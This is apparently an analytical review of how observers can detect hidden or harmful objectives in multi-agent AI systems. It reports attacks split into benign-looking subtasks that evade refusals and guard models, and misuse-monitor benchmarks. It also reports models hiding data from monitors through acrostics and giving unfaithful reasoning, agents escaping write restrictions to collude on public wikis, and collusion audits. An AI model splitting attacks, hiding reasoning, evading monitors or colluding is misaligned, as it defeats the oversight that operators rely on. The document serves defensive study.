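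To check that the subtasks looked benign, the researchers ran three guard models on them, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Each subtask was classified without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks, and the guards labelled between 96.5 and 97.3 per cent of them benign. On a random sample of 150, human judgements agreed with the guards' labels 95 to 99 per cent of the time. A pass rate of 97 per cent per subtask still leaves some room for detection, because if the flags were independent, about one task in six would have at least one of its six subtasks flagged.

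Kothamasu and colleagues then gave seven agents each task both whole and divided into subtasks. In the divided version, they cleared the conversation after every subtask, so the subtasks were linked only by the changes that earlier ones had made in the workplace. They counted a divided task as refused if the agent declined any part of it.

| | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
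| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, six agents | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents include recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. When a divided task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake in carrying it out. Safety refusals caused 3 to 32 per cent of the failures, depending on the agent. An operator who finds a failed attack in the logs therefore shouldn't assume that a safeguard stopped it.

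An agent that refused such subtasks would also have to refuse the many people who need the same thing for ordinary reasons, so it would be unfair to call the low refusal rates a simple failure of judgement. The researchers recognised the harm by looking where the agents had no reason to look. About three quarters of their checks applied fixed rules to the state of the workplace afterwards, for example by testing whether a particular row had appeared in a database. This suggests that an observer of a real system could look for harm by comparing records across tasks. The practical question is how early that comparison can reveal it.

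### When messages imply a harmful aim

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a definition. Requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ form a divided attack with harmful aim $h$ if together they are enough to accomplish $h$ but no single one is:

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h, \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The aim has to belong to a set of harmful aims, but nobody can list them all in advance, so any real monitor works from an incomplete set.

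A user can make all these requests without any harm following, because the agent may refuse. Pramod and colleagues therefore time the harm by what the agent does. They mark the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful ($E$), the first in which it commits to the overall aim ($O$), and the first tool call from then on, which carries the aim out ($O_{\text{exec}}$). The harm window is

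$$W = [E,\, O_{\text{exec}}].$$

A monitor's first flag is too early if it comes before $E$ and too late if it comes after $O_{\text{exec}}$.

In one transcript, an agent helps steal passwords from a company's employees. It drafts a fraudulent email at message 14 and at message 25 commits to sending it. It then collects the passwords from the replies and logs in. At message 67 it announces that it will send the stolen data to the attacker, and it does so at message 68. The window for flagging the attack runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag on the draft at message 14 is too early and a flag at message 71 is too late.

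Some operators would draw the window differently because they would want to stop the agent at the draft. With the window used here, a flag at message 60 counts as timely even though the employees have already given away their passwords. Locating $E$ also takes judgement. Two language models from different families marked it in the same 40 transcripts and chose the same message 67.5 per cent of the time.

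### Single-message and cumulative monitors

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including harmless ones for comparison. Pramod and colleagues had monitors score each transcript for suspicion as it unfolded, and allowed them to flag at most 10 per cent of the harmless transcripts. These are the results on divided attacks when the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B was the monitor.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
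|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The action in it | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that a first model call picks from everything so far | The agent's conduct | 93% | 50% |

The cumulative monitors caught far more of the attacks, but at most half of their first flags came at the right time, and nearly all the rest were early. The monitor that rated the tasks together often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, which an operator may not mind. Other early flags fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Fixing the threshold on separate transcripts lowered them by about 12 percentage points on average.

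The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction reaches the agent inside a tool result such as an email. On these attacks, a monitor that rated the agent's latest action separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones far better than a monitor that rated the combined intent of the tasks, even though both read the same text. The first had an AUC of 0.985 and the second 0.52. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

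Every approach had trouble with refusals. When the agent refused at the first harmful point, the monitors that rated its actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the conversations on most models, so a flag is weak evidence that the agent did anything wrong. A caveat to all these results is that a single Gemma model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools.

In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator can send each request to a different sub-agent. A monitor that reads one sub-agent's entire conversation then learns no more than one that reads a single message of the combined log. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the orchestrator's log, because every request passes through the orchestrator. This is good advice for a company that runs the orchestrator, but a provider that only supplies the model for some of the sub-agents has to work out which sessions belong together.

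### Monitors that link sessions

If the sessions come from one user account, the provider can judge the whole account instead of each session. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, gave a classifier up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts together. With Llama-3-70B as the classifier, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model they trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Judging prompts together seems to help most when the classifier can reason about how they are related.

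Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three monitors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. Another picked the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judged those. Their own method, Magnet, starts from lists that experts have written of the components each type of attack needs. For session $j$, a model reads only the agent's outputs and marks the components they supplied, which gives a row of zeros and ones $v_j$. The user's inventory is

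$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \cdots \lor v_n,$$

so a component stays in the inventory once any session has produced it. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a set share of any attack's components.

| Monitor | Flags that were correct (precision) | Attacks caught (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

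(Magnet's precision follows from its recall and the F1 score that Isak and Dressman report, which combines the two.)

Linking sessions clearly helped, but Magnet's lead of three percentage points is small. If half the scenarios were attacks, it amounts to five attacks. Magnet's recall fell less when the researchers repeated one session's messages 25 times, which crowded other evidence out of the selection used by the 20-message monitor. That monitor's recall fell from 59 to 43 per cent, and Magnet's fell from 73 to 66.

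Azarafrooz tested a language model monitor that read every prompt from every session in order. Both this monitor and one that judged sessions separately lost roughly half their recall on attacks that are visible only across sessions, although the full log fitted easily into the model's context window. Only a monitor that kept the 50 most telling fragments maintained its recall. This suggests that seeing all the evidence isn't enough if most of it is irrelevant. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and monitors from one family of models, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

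Researchers also disagree about whether a monitor should read the incoming requests or the outputs. Azarafrooz argues for the requests. The attacker's aim shapes the requests, the requests shape what the agent does, and the logs record only the result, so by the data-processing inequality the logs can't contain more information about the aim than the requests do. Isak and Dressman prefer the outputs, because anyone can write an innocent purpose into a request. Azarafrooz's conclusion follows if that causal chain is accurate, but using all the information in the requests would take an ideal reader who knows how likely each request is under each aim. A real monitor can be deceived by a cover story, as Claude was in the GTG-1002 campaign, and in that case the outputs may be safer evidence.

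### False alarms

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. A million sessions would then give the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged session is harmful is $90/10{,}089$, or about 0.9 per cent. This is almost 90 times the probability for a session chosen at random, but more than 99 flags in 100 are still false alarms. At ten minutes per session, reviewers would spend nearly 1,700 hours to find 90 harmful sessions.

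Catching every harmful session would raise the share of flags that are right only to 1 per cent. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 11,000 harmless sessions. If a second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 45 per cent of the sessions flagged by both would be harmful. But two monitors that read the same session will tend to be wrong about the same people, such as the hired security tester. Evidence from outside the session, such as a signed contract for the test, is more useful.

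Precision in a benchmark can therefore be misleading. Isak and Dressman describe their test set as balanced. If that means half of it was attacks, Magnet's results imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.6 per cent. With one attacker per 10,000 users, only about 0.2 per cent of the users it flagged would be attackers, compared with 95 per cent in the test. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate instead of using precision, but their rate of 10 per cent would still produce about 100,000 false alarms per million sessions.

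An inventory that keeps every entry can also make a harmless programmer look like an attacker, because many components of an attack, such as a login form, have ordinary uses. Suppose an attack needs three components, and a harmless programmer has a 1 per cent chance of producing each one in any session. The chance that the inventory holds all three is 0.6 per cent after 20 sessions, but 86 per cent after 300. Deleting old entries would fix this, but the inventory would then miss attackers who work slowly.

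### Privacy, split accounts and long records

To link sessions, a provider must record what each user has done and tie it to an identity. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism. False alarms make it more intrusive, since staff in the worked example would read almost 10,000 harmless sessions per million. A provider could store only an inventory of components and discard the text, but reviewers would then struggle to tell whether a flag was justified.

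All this assumes that the provider can tell which queries come from the same attacker. Brown and colleagues' method requires the provider to trace every query to a single user. Isak and Dressman assume that attackers don't spread their work over several accounts, and suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or network address. That would catch some attackers, but it would also increase surveillance of everyone else and sometimes link people who only share an office connection.

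Work at another provider is harder still to trace. Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign, so its account omits anything they did with other models. In the four-task example, a provider that sees only one task is left with a probability of 1 per cent, however good its monitor is. Companies could pool their records, and Anthropic notified industry partners after the campaign, but routinely sharing users' conversations would be a much bigger step.

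Long records are hard to monitor even within one account. The simplest monitor that Brown and colleagues tried read only a user's most recent prompts, fewer than 100, and it failed once harmless requests had pushed the harmful ones out of that range. Azarafrooz points out that when a full log outgrows the context window, the natural part to drop is the oldest, which may contain the early reconnaissance. Selecting or summarising messages saves space, but a person or program must then choose what to keep before anyone knows which harmless-looking piece will matter.

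A company that runs its own multi-agent system is in a better position to infer the overall plan than a provider monitoring other people's systems. The company usually controls the accounts, knows which agents it launched for which job, and can store the orchestrator's instructions with the sub-agents' logs. It may also have the agents' messages to each other and their written reasoning.

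## What agents' messages and stated reasoning reveal

Agents can state a purpose outright in their messages and written reasoning, which they almost never do in a tool call. Before relying on such a statement, an observer needs to ask whether the agent had any information about the overall objective, whether it wrote that information down, and whether what it wrote matches what drove its actions.

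Suppose the letter-writing agent reports that it asked the supplier for a meeting so that the manufacturer can renew its contract. If the orchestrator's goal is to buy the supplier and its instructions left this out, the agent has described its own task accurately but made a plausible, wrong guess about the overall plan. An agent can also repeat a false purpose that someone gave it, such as the defensive testing that the GTG-1002 attackers claimed to be doing. Looking for signs of deception wouldn't help in either case, because the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

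### What sub-agents know about the objective

Standard advice on delegation doesn't require the orchestrator to explain the purpose. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every sub-agent's prompt state the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the answer format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, require each prompt to be self-contained, but a prompt can meet that requirement without mentioning the overall objective.

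Some sub-agents see more than others. A fork inherits the whole conversation, and under the rules in *MS-Eval*, the orchestrator should resume an existing sub-agent when it already has relevant context. A sub-agent resumed five times has seen five pieces of the work, so an investigator with limited time should probably read its transcript early.

What an agent has read limits how much anyone can learn by asking it about the objective. Let $Y$ be the objective, $C$ everything the agent has read and $S$ its statement. If the objective can affect the statement only through what the agent has read, the data-processing inequality gives

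$$I(S;Y) \le I(C;Y).$$

Checking for the polite letter gave an outside observer about 0.06 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the aim. If the agent's instructions are no more informative than the letter, the agent is just another observer with a very narrow view, and its opinion about the aim can't provide more than 0.06 bits either, however confident it sounds.

How well sub-agents can infer the purpose of their assignments seems to be an open question, since the published work mostly describes how to brief them. Runs with randomly chosen aims could help answer it, as well as show how much the agents' logs reveal. Researchers would ask each sub-agent to assign probabilities to the possible aims after it finishes its task, then compare these with the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the same instructions. They should ask only afterwards, because asking alerts the agent that there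 is a wider aim to look for.

### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

An agent may leave out relevant information it has, or give a reason that didn't affect what it did. Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

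*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) did this with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When reinforcement learning led models to exploit such hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer suggested by a written hint, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, with no strong relationship to model size, and also varied with the kind of hint.

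| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The first two hints most resemble what a sub-agent sees in ordinary work, where it may read notes from its own earlier sessions or a suggestion from the orchestrator. If the pattern found with multiple-choice questions also holds in that work, which is very uncertain, an agent's chain of thought is more likely to reveal that it broke a rule than that it was influenced by another agent.

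The exact percentages depend heavily on the method. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. His second method of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent.

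These rates matter most when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a note from another agent. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the note influenced an action, and that agents never cite notes that had no effect. If the agent acknowledges real influences 69.7 per cent of the time, the omission lowers the probability of influence to 23 per cent. If the rate is 35.5 per cent, the probability falls only to 39 per cent. An omission is therefore much weaker evidence than a mention, which would be conclusive under these assumptions.

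Reading several agents' reasoning helps if they all had the same information. If an instruction influenced five agents, and each had an independent 30 per cent chance of leaving it out of its stated reasoning, all five would omit it in about one run in 400. But agents that run on the same model tend to omit the same things, so all five would omit it more often than that.

An orchestrator that receives only an agent's final message will miss most acknowledgements of hints. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only about 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. He suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that the answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't need to list its influences.

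Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

### What reasoning adds to actions

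Baker and co-authors, whose argument Young summarises, point out that stated reasoning is useful to a monitor if it correlates with the behaviour the monitor is looking for, even if it isn't a complete account of the computation.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by Guan and co-authors in 2025, introduced a set of tests for this. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. In some tests, the monitor must determine whether a planted change, such as a hint, affected the answer. In others, it must determine which steps the model took to a solution, or whether the output has some property, such as code that games its grader. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases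 that it correctly classifies as negative. A monitor that is right on 80 per cent of positive cases and 90 per cent of negative cases scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

In these tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same overall pattern for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its examples help explain the advantage. In one set of coding tasks, the models sometimes got around a constraint instead of solving the problem. Sol's reasoning tended to explicitly call this bypassing the constraint, which isn't obvious from the code alone. In another test, both models secretly put confidential quarterly figures into a conference recap. Sol used subtle methods, such as acrostics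 and image captions, while Astra usually left the figures in conspicuous comments in the page's code. An action-only monitor caught Sol less often than it caught Astra.

These results favour saving every sub-agent's reasoning along with its actions, but they don't show that the reasoning would reveal a multi-agent system's overall plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same output). Several frontier models scored highly. The letter-writing agent could get full marks on both measures, because its reasoning contains everything needed to write the letter, but an observer would still find nothing in it about a purchase.

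### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI qualifies this by noting that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. In those tests, Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning, while monitors that also saw its actions usually did better. But the system card also reports a decline under ordinary conditions. The scores for reading the reasoning alone and for reading everything were both lower than Sol's at most lengths.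 The score for reading actions alone was higher, partly because Astra's final answers cited the planted change more often and because of the conspicuous comments.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closes when Astra reasons at length, though not everywhere. In one set of health questions, a planted opinion from a patient shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In the coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary modular design. OpenAI thinks this wording is not necessarily deliberate, and someone reading a single transcript would struggle to tell whether it was.

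Astra can also do more than Sol without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, with no written reasoning, Astra solves half of mathematics problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires reasoning. An agent that has to work out a long plan will therefore probably leave some trace of it.

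This is less reassuring when an orchestrator divides the work, because each sub-agent gets a smaller problem. More of the steps may then be easy enough to need no written reasoning, even if the whole plan would have needed a lot. The orchestrator's chain of thought therefore matters more, since the planning is most likely to happen there.

### Messages without reasoning: the wiki posts

On 4 September 2026, four researchers published a study at collusion.wiki of about 18,000 posts that AI agents had written on public wikis, most of them on a dormant German one. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used more than 3,700 names over about six weeks. The researchers had the posts and some records of who visited the pages, but not the agents' instructions or chains of thought, so their study shows how much an observer can infer mainly from messages.

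The agents discussed their questions and deadlines, which revealed their task in some detail. Each agent had to look up answers on the web, usually to five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then about 43 minutes of downtime. Later questions had much shorter deadlines, such as 65 seconds, and the agents didn't know those questions in advance. Many agents received identical questions, so one agent's answers could save another a lot of time.

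The agents were meant to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to edit the German wiki, and in the week from 16 June they made around 13,000 edits. They asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* quotes a post from the study in which an agent lists the US states it has had questions about and asks anyone further along to add the next ones. In another post, an agent warns that the session ends after the last answer, so agents should post their results to the wiki before answering. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

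These posts reveal a joint plan that an observer could easily miss in any one agent's task. The company noze says in a blog post about the case that no instruction mentioned other agents. That seems likely, but outsiders can't check it because the researchers' data don't include the instructions.

The names alone would be weak evidence of who ran the agents, since anyone can type "OpenAIResearcher". The researchers also found that 98.5 per cent of about 17,000 edits on the German wiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. Within minutes of an edit, requests to read the same page usually came from OpenAI's web-fetching tool. People at addresses registered to OpenAI began visiting the wiki on 21 June, the day before the main activity stopped. The researchers concluded that the agents were part of an internal OpenAI deployment. OpenAI has since acknowledged the German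 wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. On most of the new ones, they can read the posts but don't know which company ran the agents.

The researchers believe this swarm was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face because the wiki agents had permission to access the web, while the Hugging Face attackers first had to escape a sandbox (Fortune, 2026).

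collusion.wiki could not establish whether the task was part of training or a test, and expects that the chains of thought would provide much more evidence about the agents' motivations and strategy. Some deleted pages can't be recovered because the wiki kept only edits of more than 64 characters. The posts are also the agents' own claims, which can be wrong. Fourteen minutes after one agent shared a trick for getting around network restrictions, another claimed that it had worked, but the post alone doesn't prove this.

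Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents came to use the same wiki. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that later agents may have known about the wiki from training. noze suggests that similar models facing the same problem independently make the same choice, as two strangers trying to meet in a city both go to the most obvious landmark. The posts fit both explanations. The agents' chains of thought might help distinguish them, because an agent that found the wiki by searching would probably have written about the search, while one that already knew the address could have gone straight there.

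Readers of agents' messages can disagree even about what the task was. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the runs as likely tests of the agents' hacking abilities. The questions and deadlines in the agents' posts make a timed lookup task the better explanation, though an observer who read mainly the posts about escaping the sandbox could reasonably think the runs tested hacking.

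### Summaries, shorthand and internal states

The wiki posts were mostly in plain English, but observers often have less to work with, sometimes because a summary has replaced the original. If a detail had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each summary, it would get through three layers of sub-agents about half the time, and nobody reading the final report could tell when it was missing.

Outside observers of commercial models may also see only summaries of the chain of thought. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing. An observer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude from a missing summary that the agent didn't reason. AISI also found that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than Sol's. It was generally understandable but contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though AISI expects some of them would make sense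 with the right context.

Agents under pressure to be brief can develop a shorthand. *GlossoGen* (2026) put agents in a simulated emergency where each had different information and could send only limited messages. When the agents also had a stage to review what had happened, sufficiently capable models developed new, non-English languages with productive grammatical rules. New agents could learn these languages, including some models too weak to have invented them.

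New agents can learn such a language, which is mildly encouraging because a monitor with enough examples might learn it too. A private code is harder to decipher from a short log. Suppose the finance and contracts agents agree at the start of each run whether "green" means the supplier is worth buying or not worth buying, and both meanings are equally likely. As with the two contract readers, neither the word nor the agreement alone reveals anything about the decision, so an observer who discards the early messages in which agents agree on terms may be unable to interpret the later ones.

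Agents can also communicate without words. As a language model reads, it stores arrays of numbers for each token, known as the KV cache, which it uses to produce later tokens. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent reasons in these internal states without writing text and passes its cache to the next agent, so an observer has no message to read. The paper proves that the recipient's output is equivalent to what it would have produced from the first agent's outputs directly.

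*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of four agents in which only the last one produces text. The memory that agent $i$ passes on is

$$\mathcal{M}_i = \mathcal{M}_{i-1} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{prefill}} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{reasoning}},$$

where $\oplus$ here means joining the pieces end to end. The three pieces are the memory from earlier agents, the states from reading the new input, and the states from reasoning about it. If the manufacturer's agents worked this way, an observer would have the finished letter and no written account of the three stages before it.

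Developers have practical reasons to let agents exchange caches instead of text. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), agents that ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B, consistently scored higher with caches than with text, and took an estimated 2.4 seconds instead of 3.0. But they transferred an average of 279 megabytes per case, so storing the exchanges for later inspection would take a lot of space. Passing a cache between different models is harder because their internal states don't match, but *Vision Wormhole* (2026) reviews several methods that translate one model's cache for another.

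A single model can also move reasoning out of its text. The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that models that reason in internal states limit what observers can see, even if nobody trains them to hide anything. After reports that Astra uses a looped architecture, several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

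An observer who has saved the agents' internal states could try to interpret them with activation probes, but this usually requires access to the model. Without that access, the observer can still use the tool calls and their results, because agents that stop writing to each other still have to act on files, accounts and websites.

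## Detecting a hidden shared objective from outcomes and model internals

Some of a system's agents may coordinate towards an objective other than the one its operator set, which researchers call collusion. Even if the agents never mention that objective, pursuing it can lower the quality of the system's work and may leave traces in the models' activations. Researchers have built tests based on these effects.

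### Regret and coalition advantage

To tell whether a system is doing worse than it should, an observer needs to know how well it could do. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, therefore audit agents on tasks with an explicit score. They write each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem,

$$\langle A, X, D, F, \alpha \rangle,$$

where $A$ is the set of agents, $X$ the decisions to make, $D$ the options for each decision, and $\alpha$ the rule for which agent makes which decision. $F$ is a set of scoring functions, each of which depends on some of the decisions, and their sum $F(x)$ is the score of a complete set of decisions $x$. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible set, $x^*$:

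$$F(x^*) - F(x).$$

A group of at least two agents counts as $\Delta$-collusive if its choices leave the score at least $\Delta$ below the best.

Suppose three of the manufacturer's agents each pick one of four jobs, and earn the points in this table. If two agents pick the same job, neither earns anything. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Accounts | Contracts | Letter | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
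| Agent 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

The best arrangement gives agent 1 the accounts, agent 2 the contracts and agent 3 the letter, for 22 points. Agents 1 and 2 earn 13 of these, but they would earn 15 if agent 2 took the letter instead. Suppose they privately agree to this. Agent 3 could still earn 5 points from the contracts, but if agent 1 falsely tells it that the contracts are finished, it may settle for the filing.

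Regret shows how much the system lost, but not who benefited. For that, Nakamura and colleagues calculate $\delta_i$, the extra points agent $i$ could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage of a group $S$ is the average of $\delta_i$ outside the group minus the average inside it:

$$\frac{1}{|A \setminus S|}\sum_{i \notin S}\delta_i - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\delta_i.$$

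| Arrangement | Total | Regret | Points for agents 1 and 2 | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 22 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Agent 2 takes the letter, agent 3 the contracts | 20 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Agent 2 takes the letter, agent 3 the filing | 16 | 6 | 15 | 4 |

The pair gains two points either way, but the coalition advantage rises only when agent 3 makes a poor choice. In the second row, agent 3 did the best it could once the letter was gone, so its own $\delta$ is zero. An observer should therefore check how many points the suspected group gained as well as the coalition advantage. These figures would change if the scoring rule penalized the system as a whole for clashes instead of the individual agents.

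A hidden objective doesn't always cause regret. Nakamura and colleagues describe a colluding agent as one that behaves as if it were maximising

$$(1-\lambda)F(x) + \lambda F_c(x),$$

where $F_c$ is the hidden objective and $\lambda$ its weight. If $F_c$ is the pair's own points, the best arrangement is worth $22 - 9\lambda$ to them, and the arrangement in the second row is worth $20 - 5\lambda$. As long as $\lambda$ is below one half, they will leave the letter to agent 3, and their choices will look exactly like those of agents with no hidden objective.

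### What the audit found

The audit uses three simulated workplaces. In one, agents divide up software tickets, and in another they schedule meetings. In the third, hospital departments schedule patients while a provisioner agent moves supplies. The agents discuss the task for several rounds before choosing.

In the main test, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. They compared these runs with control runs that had the same prompts and problems but no private channel. GPT-5.4 also rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

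They tested 19 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. With the private channel, coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19. This is weak evidence of an effect, because 11 or more would rise about a third of the time even if the channel had none. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The judge's ratings rose more reliably, by an average of 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71).

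The abstract says that most models show a propensity to collude under this test. The appendix describes the result more cautiously, mainly as attempted collusion in the agents' messages. Even that may be too strong. In one of the paper's examples, an agent privately tells its partner which job it is claiming, agrees that the partner should take another, and suggests avoiding duplicates. This looks like ordinary cooperation, except that the other agents couldn't read the message.

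The researchers then ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 random problem set-ups instead of 10 and found that coalition advantage rose significantly, by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its effect looked large in the first 10, so the estimate is probably too high. They call the result exploratory.

When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's rating rose by at least one point for 15. The measures therefore respond to deliberate collusion. Agents can also plan to collude and then fail to do it, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Colluding agents running on Kimi-K2, for example, gained little even when they chose first and better jobs were available. An observer who saw only the messages would overestimate the effect of such collusion, and might miss the collusion altogether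 if they saw only the choices.

The hospital runs show why total performance is a poor way to detect a hidden coalition. When the provisioner belonged to a coalition that sought its own reward, overall regret stayed at the normal level of 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the coalition usually gained an advantage. Overall regret rose clearly, to between 0.16 and 0.3, when a coalition that included the provisioner tried to damage the system even if doing so hurt the coalition too. Coalitions of departments alone were less effective because they controlled less. An observer with limited time should probably start with agents that control shared resources.

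The researchers also varied which agents could message each other, testing a complete network (every agent can message every other), a star (like an orchestrator with its sub-agents), a path, and three kinds of random network. The private channel seemed to have less effect in the complete network. In another test, several agents repeated the same false claim, for example that a colleague was away all week. In most networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. When each agent spread a different false claim, agents in complete and star networks could more easily check the claims with others and reject them.

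Exposing the private messages helps test whether they matter. In 40 pairs of runs with agents told to collude, the researchers had a monitor read the private channel and report any coalition planning on the public one. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. This is the same kind of check as the private-store test in Abrahamsson and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

Applying the audit to an ordinary company's agents would be harder. The company would need a numerical score for every combination of actions, and a way to credit parts of that score to individual agents. Trying every combination to find the best one also soon becomes impractical. Nakamura and colleagues let the observer use the result of a normal run instead, but this assumes that the agents did not collude during that run.

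The audit also requires the observer to know which agents might be colluding. Twenty agents form 190 pairs. If the observer tested each pair at the 5 per cent level, about nine or ten would look suspicious even if none were colluding.

### Error and goal drift

The third arrangement in the example, with 16 points, could have arisen without collusion. Agent 2 might have taken the letter because it chose first, and agent 3 might have misread the list of jobs. The regret and the coalition advantage would be the same as if they had colluded.

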